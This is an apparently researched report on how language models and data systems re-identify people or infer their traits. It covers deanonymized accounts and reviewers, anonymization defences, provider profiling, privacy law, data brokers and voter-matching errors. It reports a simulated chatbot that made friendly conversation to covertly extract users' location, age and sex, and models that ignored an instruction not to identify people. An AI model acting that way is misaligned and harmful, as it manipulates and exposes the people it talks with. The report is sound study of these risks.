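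These results are for people who are unusually easy to find. All had public web pages, and many were journalists, film-makers or company founders. Even within this group, the models' confident answers were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% for actors, who share their film credits with many other people.

Wen and Li's rule for comparing names is also lenient. It accepts any answer with a similarity score of at least 0.80, and "John Stone" scores 0.88 against "John Smith" by the standard formula. This makes the models look better than they are, though probably only slightly, because most wrong guesses would not resemble the right name that closely.

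### How well the results carry over

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, so they probably write more freely about their jobs than someone who needs a pseudonym. Removing their names afterwards does not change that. Split accounts have a different problem, because the same person wrote both halves under one username on one site. A person who keeps a second account to discuss an illness or an employer may avoid repeating anything from the first.

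Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept that their measured recall may overstate how well the attack works on ordinary users. They expect false alarms to stay rare, though precision could still fall. They also point out that the attack worked in several quite different tests, across websites, forums and years, and it would be surprising if it failed completely on real pseudonyms.

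The comparison with the Netflix method exaggerates the progress. For Hacker News, that method received only 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. For the accounts split by date, it received only the list of forums each person had posted in. The language models could use everything else in the text. The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% therefore mostly reflects how much more they can extract from writing, and is little evidence of whether they match equivalent data better. The film test was fairer because both methods started from the same films, estimated ratings and dates, though the models could apparently also read what people had said about a film.

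The figures for very large websites are extrapolations, which Lermen and colleagues call coarse. On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A straight line through these and other results, with the number of candidates on a logarithmic scale, gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. A similar line for the Reddit accounts gives 35% for a million candidates, a hundred times more than the researchers tested. When Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye checked their own scaling law over a hundredfold increase, the typical error for comparable methods was 18 percentage points.

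They also calculated that if only one target in 10,000 had an account to find, the attack could still identify 9% of the targets who had one, at 90% precision. The calculation used the split Reddit accounts and a version of the attack without the final ranking.

The test was too small to establish that 9% of such rare targets can be found at 90% precision. That would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, but the test included only about 5,000 people with no matching account. A single false alarm among them would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at the chosen threshold. No false alarms in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be only 1.5%. The result is much more convincing when matching accounts are more common. If one target in ten had one, a false-alarm rate of 0.06%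 would still leave precision at about 94%.

### Recognising writers from memory

Language models' training data probably includes Reddit and Hacker News, so the models might match some accounts using memorized information about the people. Lermen and colleagues argue that LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data, and that memorization alone would not explain why the models did better with more time to reason. They add that the danger to users is the same either way.

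Desai and colleagues show that language models can identify some writers using only what they learned in training. They gave newer models one text at a time, with no web search or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people who had not posted there. The comments were newer than the training data, so the model must have identified the writers from their earlier posts.

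Their results also weaken the argument about reasoning. For accounts that Fable 5.2 labeled a little familiar, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%, although there were only a few such accounts. For accounts it labeled very familiar, reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning can apparently help a model recall something it has only weakly memorized, so an improvement with reasoning is not good evidence that the model is using only the text it was given.

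Guessing the username behind a Reddit comment reveals something new only if the same person also writes anonymously elsewhere, because the username already appears next to the comment. Identifying a peer reviewer is more serious, because reviewers expect to stay anonymous to the authors they criticise. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public.

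*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticises earlier studies of authorship for relying on obvious clues in the text and for not separating test material from training data. Private reviews avoid the training-data problem. Obvious clues still help a great deal, however. In a separate set of 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of those who had not.

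The model's stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It was at least 25% confident for a quarter of the recent public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. These tests included many writers the model did not know, so they give a better estimate of false matches than a test in which every target is present. But the rates still depend on the choice of texts. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum and 13% in an anthropology forum.

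The models in the February tests, mainly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now several generations old. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months before Fable 5.2, named the writer of only 17% of the Reddit comments. Repeating the account-matching tests with current models would probably identify more people, at least among those who post a lot.

### Court judgments and medical letters

Some kinds of text have been harder to link to people. In a 2024 study summarised by Lermen and colleagues, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus found that language models could often identify people from Wikipedia articles with the names removed, but even the best models struggled with anonymised court decisions. The models' age may be part of the reason, as they are now old. A more lasting reason may be that Wikipedia articles describe people whose lives are already public, whereas there is little public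 information about many people in court cases for a model to learn in training or look up.

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a more recent preprint on German hospital letters, English court judgments, news and other general texts, and e-mails from the energy company Enron. Maier and colleagues combined thirteen programs that detect names and other identifiers, and replaced each identifier they detected with a realistic substitute.

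They then tried to recognise the same person in different e-mails. In the original text, the right person ranked first in 72% of searches. After the replacement, this fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% when they trained the attack on similar data. A second attack, which tried to decode the substitutes from how common different names are, recovered nobody. The remaining leaks came mainly from names the programs had missed. When Maier and colleagues replaced only names that at least two programs had detected, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and successful links rose from 0.9% to 5.1%.

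Maier concludes that hospitals should concentrate on finding every identifier. That is sensible advice against the attacks in the preprint, but neither attack used a language model that searches the web. With such a model, someone who described a rare project in an e-mail might still be easy to find after every name had been changed. Hospital letters may be safer because most patients' medical histories are not online. Another drawback of the method is that, in the e-mails, the programs wrongly flagged about 38% of the words that did not identify anyone.

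### Rewriting text as a defence

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested defences against models that search the web. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an earlier attack had apparently identified the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. They applied several defences to the interviews, attacked each version with three language models, and measured how much useful information was left.

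| Treatment | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| Rewriting by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Rewriting by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| Older method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, their own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
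| Differential privacy, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59% |

AURA first has a model search the web to find which details could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, generates several replacements, and chooses the one that reveals least. If two are equally safe, it keeps the more informative one. A simpler version of AURA, which looked only for eight standard attributes such as age and occupation, left 3 to 14 people identifiable. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from finding the unusual details in each interview.

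Differential privacy with an ε of 10 per word defeated the attackers, but it did so by removing all the useful content from the text. The formal guarantee at this setting is also very weak, since it allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000 per word.

Wen and Li explain that masking names does little to prevent identification because a phrase that combines a job, a project and a period of time may contain no names. On 143 of their artificial interviews, masking changed only 0.42% of the characters. Mean accuracy across twelve attackers fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one attacker still identified 85% of the speakers.

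Replacing some of the identifying facts with false ones worked better, reducing accuracy to 34%, but some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest and disregarded them as transcription errors. Researchers who use the interviews would not be warned about the false details and might draw conclusions from them.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, but on a different task. A language model tried to recover the original details from 100 messages with substituted identifiers and recovered none. In the interview studies, the attackers could identify a speaker from the details that remained.

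Paraphrasing can also hide a writer's style. When Desai and colleagues had a model reword Reddit comments to make their authors harder to recognise, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. Paraphrasing protected well-known authors much less. Given 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it named the right author for 32 of the originals and about 28 of the reworded versions.

AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but at present the models rarely do. In Desai and colleagues' tests, even the models that refused most often did so for fewer than 2% of the texts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect this use, because summarising a profile or comparing two texts is usually harmless. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines cases in which a model works out who someone is during an ordinary analysis that nobody intended as an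 attack.

Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone. Mean accuracy fell to 22%, lower than with any of their changes to the text, but some models ignored the instruction. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the right person in its search results, and in 58% it still described the person in some detail. One such answer gave the person's field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough for a reader to look the person up.

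## Chatbot and platform accounts: what a provider can infer about its users

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network already has the email address or phone number the user signed up with, and may also have their card details, so it doesn't need to search for the person behind an account. Unless several people share the account, the company can't attach the activity to the wrong person, so its mistakes are mostly wrong guesses about attributes such as the user's age or politics.

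The provider also holds far more material than an outsider, often years of private messages and searches. Some users state their age or home town, so the provider can train a model on their data and use it to infer the same details about everyone else, much as Target did with the women on its baby-shower registry. The provider can also keep messages that today's model can't interpret and try again with a better one.

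### An old remark and a newer model

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting to make a hook turn, which is a right turn from the left-hand lane. A program that searches for place names would find nothing in this remark, but GPT-4 named Melbourne, the city best known for hook turns.

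Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a chatbot's users live in Melbourne and that they are 500 times as likely as other users to mention hook turns. When a user mentions hook turns, the odds that they live in Melbourne rise from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of 83%. A model that has never learned the term would leave the probability at 1% after reading the same remark.

Staab and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested several models on the same Reddit comments. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 inferred 51% of the writers' traits correctly, the largest 66%, and GPT-4 85.5%. The writers posted the comments between 2012 and early 2016, before such models existed, so they had no way to judge what a model could later infer from them.

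### Traits inferred from Reddit and Twitter

Staab and colleagues created the answer key for that test themselves by reading 520 Reddit profiles and labelling up to eight traits for each, with a score for how certain they were. Unlike the models, they could see which forums the comments came from and could search the web in difficult cases.

The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong. It covers only the 1,066 labels of which those readers were reasonably certain, out of a possible 4,160 (eight traits for each of 520 people). The test did not assess GPT-4's guesses for the other three-quarters, where the text gave human readers too little evidence.

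*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents. One plans the work, one collects posts, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions between those details. On an artificial set of comments with known answers, AutoProfiler inferred some traits more accurately than GPT-4 did on the Reddit profiles.

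| Trait | GPT-4 on real Reddit profiles (Staab and colleagues) | AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on artificial comments (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| Location | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| Age | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 95.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 81.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 75.6% |

Income was the hardest trait in both tests, although the Reddit figure comes from only 40 people. Du and colleagues also tested AutoProfiler on real tweets, from which they had masked names, places and numbers. Between 82% and 90% of the traits it inferred were correct with the older models, and 89% to 91% with GPT-5. (Their figures of 85% to 92% for the older models measure how often GPT-4 could name a verified Twitter user from the inferred profile, which is closer to the account matching in the previous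 section.)

Du and colleagues checked those traits more thoroughly for some groups than for others. For academics and PhD students, they compared the traits with the person's web pages. For public figures, they gave a separate copy of GPT-4 the person's real name and asked whether each trait fitted. That copy may share the first one's mistakes, and it can easily accept a vague trait. For 250 Reddit users, they had no independent answers, so two of the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 inferred traits by hand. These checks also measure only precision, so a system that stated a few safe facts about each person would score well.

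As with the interviews in the previous section, masking explicit details helped only partly. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes place names, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on comments that stated a trait outright and had little effect on those that only hinted at one.

A chatbot can also draw out personal details by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made pleasant conversation with the hidden purpose of finding out where its users lived, their age and their sex. The users were also simulated, and were instructed not to reveal these details. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot got 59% of them right. Its accuracy for sex was 68%, compared with about 50% for random guessing, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it would work on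 real people.

### Real ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used data closer to what a provider sees. The researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and used a survey and the recruiting platform's records as ground truth. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, study, habits or mood. Of the messages with personal information, only 1.5% concerned the user's age and 0.3% their gender.

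The researchers then removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender, religion or family role. They gave the remaining messages to Llama 3.3, an older open model, and asked it to infer three traits for each of 1,057 users. The percentages below are calculated from the study's results for each group.

| Trait | Users classified correctly | Correct if one always guesses the commonest answer |
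|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% |

Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A conventional model that used simple features of the messages did almost as well on age, at 0.48.

Incomplete redaction may partly explain the country result. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named places, but their methods section describes using that step only to count disclosures. The filter they used to exclude messages did not check for locations, so a question about jobs in Lagos could have stayed in. Most of the Brazilians could also be identified because they wrote in Portuguese.

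Llama classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It didn't place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age range. It inferred the correct country for only 53% of the Pakistanis. Of the 124 times it named a country outside the four in the study, 113 were the United States or Britain. Its explanations treated technical skill as a sign of being Western and fluent English as a sign of being American.

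A provider would have the messages that the researchers removed, better models, and many more users to learn from. So it should make fewer mistakes than Llama 3.3, but nobody outside the companies can say how many fewer. The most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) was a single conversation from which a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes. A typical conversation presumably reveals less.

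For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella could also compare ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT was the best source for inferring education (an F1 of 0.78), age (0.54) and voting (0.52), while YouTube searches were best for religion (0.83) and Google searches for income (0.62). A company with several such services could combine them to fill gaps, although the study did not test this.

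### Reading a platform's guesses from its adverts

Facebook shows different adverts to different people, so an outsider who can see someone's adverts may learn some of what Facebook has inferred about them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 435,000 adverts that 891 Australian volunteers saw between 2021 and 2023. A browser extension recorded the adverts, and the volunteers answered a questionnaire about themselves.

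Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly inferred gender for 75% of the volunteers, age bracket for 41% and party for 40%. It correctly inferred income bracket for only 9%, no better than always guessing the most common bracket in the census.

The census is a poor baseline for the other traits because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the most common gender in the census would have been right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other would have been right for about 64%. Compared with that second guess, the adverts improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The baseline for party preference was right for only 3% of the volunteers, so it was easy to beat.

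Chen and colleagues also asked six people to infer traits from the adverts in 100 short browsing sessions. They got gender right 74% of the time on average, compared with 76% for GPT-5. The best model got education right 51% of the time, compared with 34% for the people. The model worked from written descriptions of the adverts, while the people looked at the images.

Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the option to target adverts by politics, health, religion or sexual orientation in 2022. Chen and colleagues argue that this did not stop adverts from leaking such information, because the delivery system still learns which groups respond to which adverts. Someone could collect those adverts with an ordinary-looking browser extension, such as a coupon finder.

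### Meta: chatbot conversations and advertising

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and adverts it shows them. For example, a user who chats about hiking might then see adverts for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but MacRumors (2025) reports that they cannot opt out of this use of their conversations. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, the change does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta says only that it covers "most regions".

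*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. Someone who never uses the chatbot may therefore still appear in its data, just as phone numbers once reached Facebook through friends' contact lists.

Meta states that it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show adverts. This leaves open whether it uses them to choose posts, and what it does when harmless topics reveal a sensitive trait. The Facebook likes study identified most gay users from such harmless topics. Meta could probably make similar inferences, but its announcement is not evidence that it does. Meta gives no error rate for the inferences it does make.

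### OpenAI: age prediction

Since January 2026, OpenAI has openly estimated whether each ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use. OpenAI's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts content such as sexual role play and graphic violence.

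OpenAI admits that the prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate on either page. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them.

The rate at which the system mistakes adults for minors is unknown, but even a low rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT also had 900 million adult users and the system misclassified 5% of them, it would put 45 million adults in teen mode alongside 88 million actual minors. Adults would then hold about a third of the accounts in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were misclassified.

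An outside test in October 2026 found that the system missed obvious evidence. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Staged conversations can't provide an error rate for real teenagers, who may differ in the other signals. But any current language model can understand "I'm 13", so the result shows that a provider may not act on what its model can infer.

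Users can see their age category in the settings. To correct a wrong guess, an adult in teen mode has to give more personal data, either a selfie or an identity document, to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

OpenAI also shows adverts to people on its free and cheapest paid plans. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI chooses them using the current question, the user's rough location and their device, and asks for consent before using earlier conversations. Users can turn personalisation off, and can see and delete the data behind it. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. It also says that it shows no adverts near topics such as health and politics, or to users it predicts are under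 18. A wrong age prediction can therefore expose a child to adverts or hide them from an adult.

### Google: linking mail, photos and searches

In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which connects its Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini could already retrieve items from these services, and that it can now reason across them and offer suggestions of its own. For example, it can find a number plate in an old photo or help plan a family holiday. To plan the holiday well, it has to infer who is in the family and what they like.

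The feature is optional, and Google's *Personal Intelligence* says users decide which services to connect. *Google’s Gemini AI will use what it knows about you* quotes Google's Josh Woodward as saying that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data, which is weaker than a promise not to make them. Woodward also warns that Gemini may connect unrelated topics or fail to account for a user's divorce, but he doesn't say how often this happens.

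Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes the aim as reasoning over "disparate and vast amounts of personal data sources" in real time. Zaman and Garimella inferred religion, income and voting from these kinds of data. However, Google presents the feature as help for the user, and its descriptions do not establish that Google compiles such traits or sells advertising based on them.

### Inferred facts in law

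When a company stores a prediction next to a user's name, the user is clearly identifiable, so there is no dispute over anonymity as there was in the IQVIA cases. The GDPR still applies only if the prediction counts as information about the user, and it took longer to settle whether assessments of people do. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were. In 2017 it ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. A prediction of a user's age or politics is more like the examiner's comments than the legal analysis.

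An inference can also be sensitive data, which companies may use only under stricter conditions. In a 2022 case, Lithuanian officials had to name their partners in declarations that an ethics commission published online. The court ruled that publishing a partner's name was processing sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. A year later, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that the protection applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it, so a false inference about someone's religion can also count. Taken literally, these rulings would make almost any long chat history sensitive, and it is unclear how strictly regulators will apply them.

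Europeans can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. Correction works well for a wrong age but less well for an estimate that a user has a 70% chance of supporting some party, because the estimate may be sound for people like her and still mislead about her. California's privacy law also covers inferences that a company draws to build a consumer's profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences, although the company does not have to reveal trade secrets such as how its algorithm works.

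Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology and law at Oxford, argued in 2019 that such rights are not enough. As Zaman and Garimella summarise their argument, data protection law gives people rights over the data a company collects, but "virtually no protection" against what it infers. Given the later rulings, that claim is too strong for sensitive traits. But a user who can see an inference still has little power to make the company show that it was reasonable.

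Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy, or that are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, the company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

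Part of this arguably exists already, since the GDPR requires companies to process data fairly and keep it accurate, and stricter enforcement might have much the same effect. The reliability requirement is more awkward, because a company can't show that its guesses about religion are accurate without learning the true religion of at least some users. Better models would also make intrusive inferences easier to justify, so the protection would depend heavily on whether regulators were willing to call some accurate inferences unacceptable.

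Regulators would also have to decide which groups of users to measure accuracy for, since a model can do well on average and still be right about only half of the women, as Llama 3.3 was.

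## Bought consumer profiles and merged government lists: how often they are wrong

Data brokers sell information about people they have no dealings with. Unlike a chatbot company, which knows which account each message came from, they build profiles from shops, websites, apps and public registers, so they can mix up two people as well as draw wrong conclusions about one person. Governments run the same risk when they compare lists from different agencies.

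### Shared keys and filled gaps

Brokers mostly join records on a key that two companies share, such as an email address or phone number, which the companies often hash first. SHA-256, a common hash formula, turns any address into a code of 64 letters and digits, and nobody can run it backwards. If Nora gives the same email address to a pharmacy and a furniture shop, both will compute the same code, and a broker can join her purchases without seeing the address.

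Anyone who knows Nora's address can still identify her by hashing it and looking for the resulting code in the file. They can also hash a long list of addresses and see which codes appear. Phone numbers don't require a list, since there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds. In 2024 FTC staff reminded companies that hashing does not make data anonymous. Adding a secret to the formula would stop outsiders from computing the codes, but companies that want to match their customers have to share the secret, so it would not hide Nora from them.

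Hashed keys cause different mistakes from the match weights used for names. One mistyped letter produces a completely different code, so the broker misses the link. The broker can also make a false link when two people use the same key. For example, a couple can share an email address, or a phone company can give a cancelled number to a new customer. The new customer's purchases then end up in the previous owner's profile.

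Many online profiles depend instead on cookies, small files that identify a browser but not the person using it. Neumann and Tucker's *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* cites industry figures showing that, among firms that buy consumer data, 76% buy age, 61% gender, 50% household income and 40% education. Few websites ask visitors for these details, so brokers infer them from what people read. Brokers can also find patterns among people whose age they know and use those patterns to predict other people's ages, much as Kosinski and colleagues did with Facebook likes. A company that buys a list of women aged 35 to 44 usually can't tell which ages the women gave themselves and which were inferred.

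### Checking the labels

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 categories that 19 data brokers used to label people. Over four weeks in late 2016, they matched cookies the brokers had labelled to cookies belonging to members of Pureprofile, a survey company, in four English-speaking countries. The members had already told Pureprofile their age and sex, so the researchers could compare each label with the member's own answer.

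| Broker's label | Correct, on average | Share of the population with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Male and aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The "male" label was correct 42% of the time on average, ranging from 25.7% for the worst of 14 brokers to 62.7% for the best. Neumann and colleagues compared this with the 50% expected from random guessing, a figure they based on the general population. If men made up only 42% of the matched members, random labels would also have been right 42% of the time. That explanation seems more likely than the brokers having data that tended to identify the wrong sex.

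Shared computers may account for some of the errors. The label was right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with children. Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to family members sharing devices, but it could also arise if more mothers than fathers joined the panel.

The interest labels did much better, but they defined interest broadly. Anyone who played, watched or wanted to read about any kind of sport counted as interested in it. Neumann and colleagues also compared the labels with population figures that measured something different. For travel, they used the share of Australians with a passport, and for fitness, the share who exercised enough to benefit their health. Some of the apparent improvement over chance may come from these mismatched definitions.

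### When a weak signal pays

Advertisers can reply that some labels can be wrong as long as targeting gets more of their adverts to the intended people at a worthwhile price. Neumann and colleagues tested this by asking six advert-buying platforms to show a charity's adverts to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the adverts reached such men, compared with the 26.5% expected by chance. The platforms may have done so much better than the labels alone because they chose websites as well as labels.

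Targeting raised the price of a thousand banner adverts from $1.67 to $4.20. A thousand banners that reached the right men therefore cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without it. For video adverts, which are expensive even without targeting, the cost was about $32 with targeting and $45 without it. So the reply is correct for video, at least at these average prices, but not for banners.

Bought labels may not be the best signal available. In a 2023 audit of lists of IT decision-makers, Neumann and other researchers found that an advertiser could do better than with these lists by using a publisher's own data, or simply by choosing pages on a suitable subject.

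The advertisers' defence depends on averaging results over many people. The label "aged 35–44" was right 78% more often than chance, which helps an advertiser who loses less than half a cent on each misdirected banner, but it was still wrong for two out of three people. A lender using labels this weak might profit over thousands of applicants, but each person it wrongly turned down would be harmed, and its correct decisions about others would not make up for that.

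The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The full version of *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) covers five field tests with 15 brokers. Sapiezynski (2024), one of the researchers, reports in a summary that better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. An advertiser may not care if a poor household is missing, but American businesses also use brokers to confirm people's identities and check their backgrounds, as Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) note in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*. People on low incomes are less likely to own property or be registered to vote, so they leave fewer official records for a broker to find, and an applicant may fail an identity check simply because the broker has no record of her.

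### Two thousand people with one name

Government agencies that compare lists often have only names and birth dates to go on. Suppose 2,000 voters share a name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days. They form

2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs,

and each pair has one chance in 21,915 of sharing a birth date. The expected number of pairs that share both is 1,999,000 / 21,915, or about 91, even if nobody appears on the list twice.

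This is surprising because any one of these voters has only about a 9% chance of sharing a birth date with another. But the computer compares every voter with every other, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. Twenty voters with a rarer name form only 190 pairs, so the expected number of coincidences is less than 0.01. People who share a name also tend to be closer in age, because names go in and out of fashion. If all 2,000 voters had been born within 20 years, we would expect 274 coincidences.

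### Crosscheck

Kansas ran a programme called Crosscheck to find people registered to vote in two states. At its height, it compared the voter rolls of more than two dozen states. It reported pairs of registrations with the same first name, surname and birth date.

Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist, and colleagues studied it in *One Person, One Vote* (2020). They first estimated how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election by counting the pairs of votes that shared a name and birth date in national records, then subtracting the number of pairs expected by coincidence. That left about one double voter for every 4,000 voters, and the true rate may be lower because officials sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. At that rate, the 2,000 voters in the example would include an average of 0.5 double voters, alongside 91 coincidental matches.

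Goel and colleagues then examined a proposal to cancel the older of any two registrations with the same name and birth date. Some states had also shared parts of voters' Social Security numbers, so the researchers could tell which pairs belonged to one person. They estimated that the cancellations could impede about 300 lawful votes for every double vote they prevented.

The ratio is so high partly because double voting is rare, so it does not measure how often the matches were wrong. Many pairs did belong to one person who had moved and never cancelled the old registration. Finding those is a legitimate use of matching if officials check before they remove anyone. Requiring the last four digits of the Social Security number to match would have removed most coincidental pairs, because two strangers share those digits only about once in 10,000 times. The expected number of coincidental pairs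 would fall from 91 to about 0.01. Kansas agreed to suspend Crosscheck in 2019 as part of a settlement of a lawsuit over leaked voter information.

### SAVE after 2025

A search with a correct Social Security number can still return a wrong answer about the person. The US government created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1987 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Election offices rarely used it because they had to pay for each query, enter voters one at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*). In 2025 the government dropped the fees, allowed bulk uploads and connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department records. Officials could then search by full Social Security number or by its last four digits.

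The government told the Supreme Court that the new version had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,300.

A December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work, examined detailed results from four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22% of the people flagged there were citizens. That is a share of the people SAVE flagged, but Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes it as at least one in five American voters. A fifth of the voters checked nationally would be 13 million people.

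If the 22% held everywhere, about 6,300 of the 28,635 flagged voters would be citizens, or roughly one in 10,000 voters checked. For a voter who has received a letter questioning her citizenship, the relevant figure is 22%, because she is already among the few who were flagged. The error rate across all voters checked is low, and supporters of SAVE call the system efficient. The Washington Times (2026) quotes one who compares it with E-Verify, a system for checking new employees, which the government says wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 people.

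Some counties found much higher error rates. The Washington Times reports that SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, Texas, and that the county said the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them. The Texas Tribune reports that more than half of the voters flagged in Boone County, Missouri, were citizens. Counties with striking errors attract reporters, so these figures are not a guide to the national rate, but they suggest that error rates vary a lot from place to place.

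Some errors come from out-of-date records. *What Is the SAVE System?*, by the Campaign Legal Center, a voting-rights group critical of SAVE, explains that the system checks Social Security data first. If that data lists someone as born abroad, SAVE tries other federal records, but as of December 2025 it could not search the Department of Homeland Security's files without an immigration number, which Social Security often lacks. An immigrant who got a Social Security number before becoming a citizen may therefore still appear as a noncitizen, because SAVE has matched the right person to an old record. One of the flagged voters in Boone County had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony, with help from a member of the election office's staff.

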